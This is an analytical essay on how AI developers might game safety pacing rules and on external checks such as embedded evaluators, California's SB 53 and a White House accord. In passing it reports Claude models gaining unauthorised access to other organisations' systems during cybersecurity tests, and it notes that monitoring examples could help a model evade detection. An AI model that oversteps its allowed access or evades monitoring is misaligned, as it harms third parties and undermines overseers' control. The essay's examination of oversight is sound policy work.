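Moving targets give companies a reason to hold back good results, a problem known as the ratchet effect. Managers of Soviet factories knew that if they beat this year's target, planners would probably raise next year's. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calculated how much this effect weakens a bonus. In his model, planners raise the target by a fraction λ of any excess over the last one, and the firm discounts future income at a rate *r* per period. Once harder future targets are counted, producing one more unit is worth 1 / (1 + λ/*r*) of the immediate bonus. If λ is 50% and *r* is 10%, that is one sixth of the bonus.

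*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner that does not know how much a firm can produce and revises the firm's incentives after seeing its results. The planner might do better by promising to ignore those results, but once it has seen them, it gains by demanding more. A productive firm that expects this has a reason to look unproductive.

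A trajectory-based standard can create the same problem. Suppose a developer's capability grows by 20% each generation, and the standard requires a measure of its safeguards, now at 100, to grow by at least as much. A new discovery could raise the measure to 140 in the next generation, but the developer expects to reach only 147 in the generation after that, a 5% rise that would fail the standard.

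| Choice | Next generation (needs 120) | Generation after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the whole discovery now | 140 | 147, but needs 168 | Passes, then fails |
| Hold part of it back | 120 | 147, and needs 144 | Passes twice |

The developer gets a better record by giving the public weaker safeguards for one model generation. Regulators could remove this incentive by measuring all progress from a fixed starting point. Measured this way, capability would have grown 44% over the two generations and safeguards 47%, so the developer would pass whether or not it had held any safeguards back.

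### A constant bias and a growing one

Suppose a developer's next three models have true capabilities of 100, 130 and 169, and the fixed threshold is 160. Capability grows by 30% each time, and the third model crosses the threshold. The table shows what an outsider would see if the developer misreported the scores.

| What the developer reports | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Past 160? | Measured growth |
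|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 130 | 169 | Yes | 30%, then 30% |
| Every score 10% too low | 90 | 117 | 152 | No | 30%, then 30% |
| The second score 10% too low, the third 19% | 100 | 117 | 137 | No | 17%, then 17% |
| The first score 20% too high | 120 | 130 | 169 | Yes | 8%, then 30% |

Under-reporting every score by 10% evades the threshold but leaves measured growth at 30%, so a constant percentage bias does not affect a rule about growth. This is an advantage because such a bias can arise without lying, for example if a developer's testers always miss a tenth of what its models can do.

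A growing bias is more useful under such a rule. If a developer's safeguards improved by 20% each generation, it would fail with true capability growth of 30% but pass with reported growth of 17%. To keep passing this way, it would have to shrink the share of capability it reports by a tenth each generation. After ten generations it would be reporting only about a third of what its models could do, which customers and rivals would surely notice. The developer couldn't keep this up indefinitely, but a few generations may be enough to do serious harm.

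Inflating the starting measurement makes the next increase look small. This works only once if the rule compares each model with the one before, but it benefits the developer permanently if the rule compares every model with the first. In the second case, the third model appears to be only 41% above the first when it is really 69% above. A fixed starting point therefore removes the ratchet effect but makes the starting figure much more valuable to manipulate, so outsiders most need to check that first measurement.

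### When safety keeps pace but harm does not fall

Even with perfect measurement, a rule that limits only the growth of harm can allow an unacceptable level of harm to continue. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model, the safeguards fail 10% of the time, and each success causes one unit of harm. The expected harm is 100 units a year. The next model doubles the harm from each success, while better safeguards cut the failure rate to 5%. The same 1,000 attempts now lead to 50 successes that cause two units each, so the expected harm is still 100 units a year.

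By this measure, the developer passes because capability and safety have both doubled, even if society should tolerate no more than 10 units of harm. A risk threshold of 10 units would have stopped both models, provided that someone could estimate the harm.

Constant expected harm can also conceal a change in the kind of harm. After ten doublings, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. There would be roughly one success every ten years instead of 100 small ones a year, and it would be about a thousand times as harmful as each of those. Regulators would have almost no incidents to count before it happened.

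### Five ways to game a rule

Developers could use the moves in this table under any of the three kinds of rule, but the details differ.

| Move | Fixed threshold | Trajectory-based standard | Competitor-relative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine the line | Raise the threshold as a model approaches it | Reset the starting point, or change how much safety progress is enough | Choose a more dangerous rival as the baseline |
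| Test weakly | Works if the true score is only slightly above the line | Works if testing gets weaker with each model | Works if the developer tests its own model less thoroughly than the rival's |
| Set easy goals | Require only safeguards that already exist | Choose milestones that are almost complete | Call weak safeguards "comparable" to a rival's |
| Switch to an unmeasured input | Keep each training run below a compute threshold and improve the model in other ways | Improve capability through a stage of training that the measure misses | Compare models only on abilities where the rival is strong |
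| Delay disclosure | Use a model internally before announcing that it has crossed | Report safety gains promptly and capability gains later | Wait for a rival to release something as dangerous |

Most of these moves also have an innocent explanation. A company may revise a threshold because it has learned something, as Anthropic said of several of its changes. It may train models differently because the new method works better. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

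Switching inputs is probably the hardest form of gaming to prevent by rewording the rule. As the dispute over pretraining loss showed, a limit on one stage of training gives developers a reason to put more effort into another. An outsider who can see only the measured stage will not notice the shift, but someone who can see how the company uses its staff and computing power might.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

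In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them at other frontier developers. He wanted outsiders with employee-like access to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He considers this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

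Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk depends partly on things that can't be tested by examining the model alone, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo has a stake in this because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument does not depend on who does the work.

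Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

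The METR team has six people, who have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions about safety without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

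These terms give METR more freedom than it had in some of its earlier work that year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus its own tests over ten working days | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
| October: misalignment section of the August Risk Report | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
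| November: AI research section and the pace of progress | The internal report, extensive other data and interviews | Could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
| From 15 October: embedded team | Employee-like access | No veto; can require some redactions |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) relied on a questionnaire, an interview with one member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's contribution to research, and scores from 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few tests of its own. This was enough for a preliminary judgement, but it left Anthropic in control of most of the evidence. If Anthropic's own tests had been weak, METR would probably not have discovered it.

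### What METR found in the Risk Reports

METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before it received this access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February Risk Report on automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey was too small, had poorly framed questions, and provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

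The doubts about surveys seem well founded. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company was progressing only about twice as fast as before. A researcher who can write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

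The August Risk Report had a new policy on redactions. It also included a review of the misalignment assessment written by Claude, which is not very independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report on his blog, thezvi. METR did review the report, in two parts.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the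 assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

This reason for agreeing matters a great deal for a trajectory-based standard. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, that protection disappears as the model becomes more capable, and the developer would have to replace it with safeguards it has not yet shown to work. A reader who learned only that METR and Anthropic both considered the risk low would not know this.

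The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since they could help an attacker or a model avoid detection. But readers of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and only an outsider with access to the internal version could tell them so.

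In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Their disagreement over the threshold for automated AI research was therefore about whether an early warning had been due. Anthropic also thought its private estimate of the acceleration, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the public text that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production systems. That share doesn't show how much faster the company was improving its models, which is what the threshold measured.

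While preparing to share records with METR, Anthropic also found an incident that its own search had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August, which contained a fourth incident from January.

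Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and the company found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic, rather than METR, discovered the fourth incident, but it looked at the records again because of the prospect of showing them to someone else. Prompting a company to recheck its own records is one of the most common benefits of an audit.

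METR's reports may also have affected what Anthropic told investors. Anthropic said in one version of its prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold, and in a later version that it had. METR published its November findings between the two. No public evidence shows that METR caused the change. Securities law is another possible reason, because a company can face heavy liability for misleading investors in a prospectus.

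### What access cannot settle

Embedded evaluators are well placed to detect weak testing, because they can examine how much effort a company put into its tests and ask for better ones. They can also detect delay. While working at Anthropic, METR learned when each model became available to most employees, including models the company never released. Outsiders who see only public launches cannot know whether a stronger, unreleased model is already helping to build its successor.

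METR still depended on Anthropic for its evidence. The company could decline individual requests, although the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Its reports also took time. The November review concerned models from 15 July, so the public waited almost four months to learn that those models might have crossed the threshold.

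Redactions also limit what readers can check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. An evaluator could confirm that a company followed its policy and still learn little about the danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions about risk as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

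Publication would let other researchers judge the evaluators as well as the company, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient evaluator. It would also give rival developers enough detail to try the safety methods themselves. But the same details may help rivals build stronger models, which is Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but the company usually decides what to redact.

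Evaluator access and transparency do not make an easy goal harder. If a developer promises only to finish a project that is nearly complete, an evaluator can truthfully report that the developer kept its promise. Someone other than the developer also has to be able to say that the promise was too weak.

### California's law and the White House accord

California's SB 53 gives some promises legal force but lets developers write them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company just above that line earns $1 million in about 18 hours, so a single fine would be a weak deterrent, though the publicity from a state lawsuit might be a stronger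 one.

A developer can reduce its legal risk under SB 53 by promising less. If one company promises to pause at a defined threshold and another promises to "consider appropriate measures", only the first has given the state a clear promise to enforce. The law could therefore encourage the vague wording and easy goals that make frameworks hard to check. A developer may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

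SB 53 is more useful against misreporting. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about how a large developer manages them. It also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters because staff usually know about weak testing or delayed disclosures before outsiders do. But the law does not require an independent audit, so the state may have to rely on those employees or on evaluators the company chose to admit.

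AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) On 3 December the White House set deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

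Under this timetable, companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could use January to gather evidence, but a company will have chosen its auditor without knowing exactly what the auditor must check. The contents of the standards will matter more than the dates, because if the standards require only that a company has internal controls and follows them, an auditor could approve a company whose thresholds are far too high.

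| Check | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the checker | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic, though evaluators form their own views of risk | Anthropic | A critical public report |
| SB 53 | The developer, within legal requirements | California's attorney general enforces the law | A fine, as well as bad publicity |
| White House accord | Minimum standards still to come | The developer | No penalty under a voluntary accord |
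| Bank supervision | Regulators | Regulators | Fines, binding orders and limits on growth |

### Who should set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with banking. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks the evaluators at Anthropic differ decisively from bank supervisors, who are there only because the government requires them and threatens large fines. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and its concern about AI was not great enough to delay the sale.

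Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside those staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

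METR's record partly addresses this concern. Andersen earned large consulting and auditing fees from Enron, while METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment. METR's later reports were also more critical than one would expect from a captured evaluator. But Karpf wrote in September, before the embedded team started, and he was concerned about the revolving door's effects over years. A few critical reports cannot show that evaluators will stay independent when their findings could cost the company billions of dollars.

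Government supervisors can fail too. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses and, when they did identify problems, did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Legal authority helps only if supervisors use it in time, but it lets them order a company to change, which METR cannot do.

Companies have a reasonable case for acting before the law does. Legislation is slow, and a voluntary trial can show lawmakers what is practical. If one developer lets outsiders see its unreleased models' scores without exposing its secrets, others will find it harder to argue that this is impossible. In his November essay, Amodei calls this effect on rivals a "Race to the Top". Within weeks of his September proposal, the White House accord called for outside auditors or evaluators, though that does not prove Anthropic's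 example was the reason.

Karpf replies that Anthropic is asking the government to require what Anthropic already does, which would demand little of Anthropic and burden its competitors. He prefers to begin with regulators, and cites the argument of Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. His suspicion is a fair starting point, but one can test it by comparing what a company proposes with what it practises. Embedded evaluators fit his description, because Anthropic had committed to them before asking for a law. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's November essay does not fit, because it would restrain Anthropic far more than the 14 days it has adopted.

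Neither comparison settles who should decide. A company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons, and a sincere company can change its mind about a rule that becomes expensive. If the law required embedded evaluators and protected their right to publish, Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement after a report it disliked, and its competitors could not avoid such reports by keeping evaluators out.
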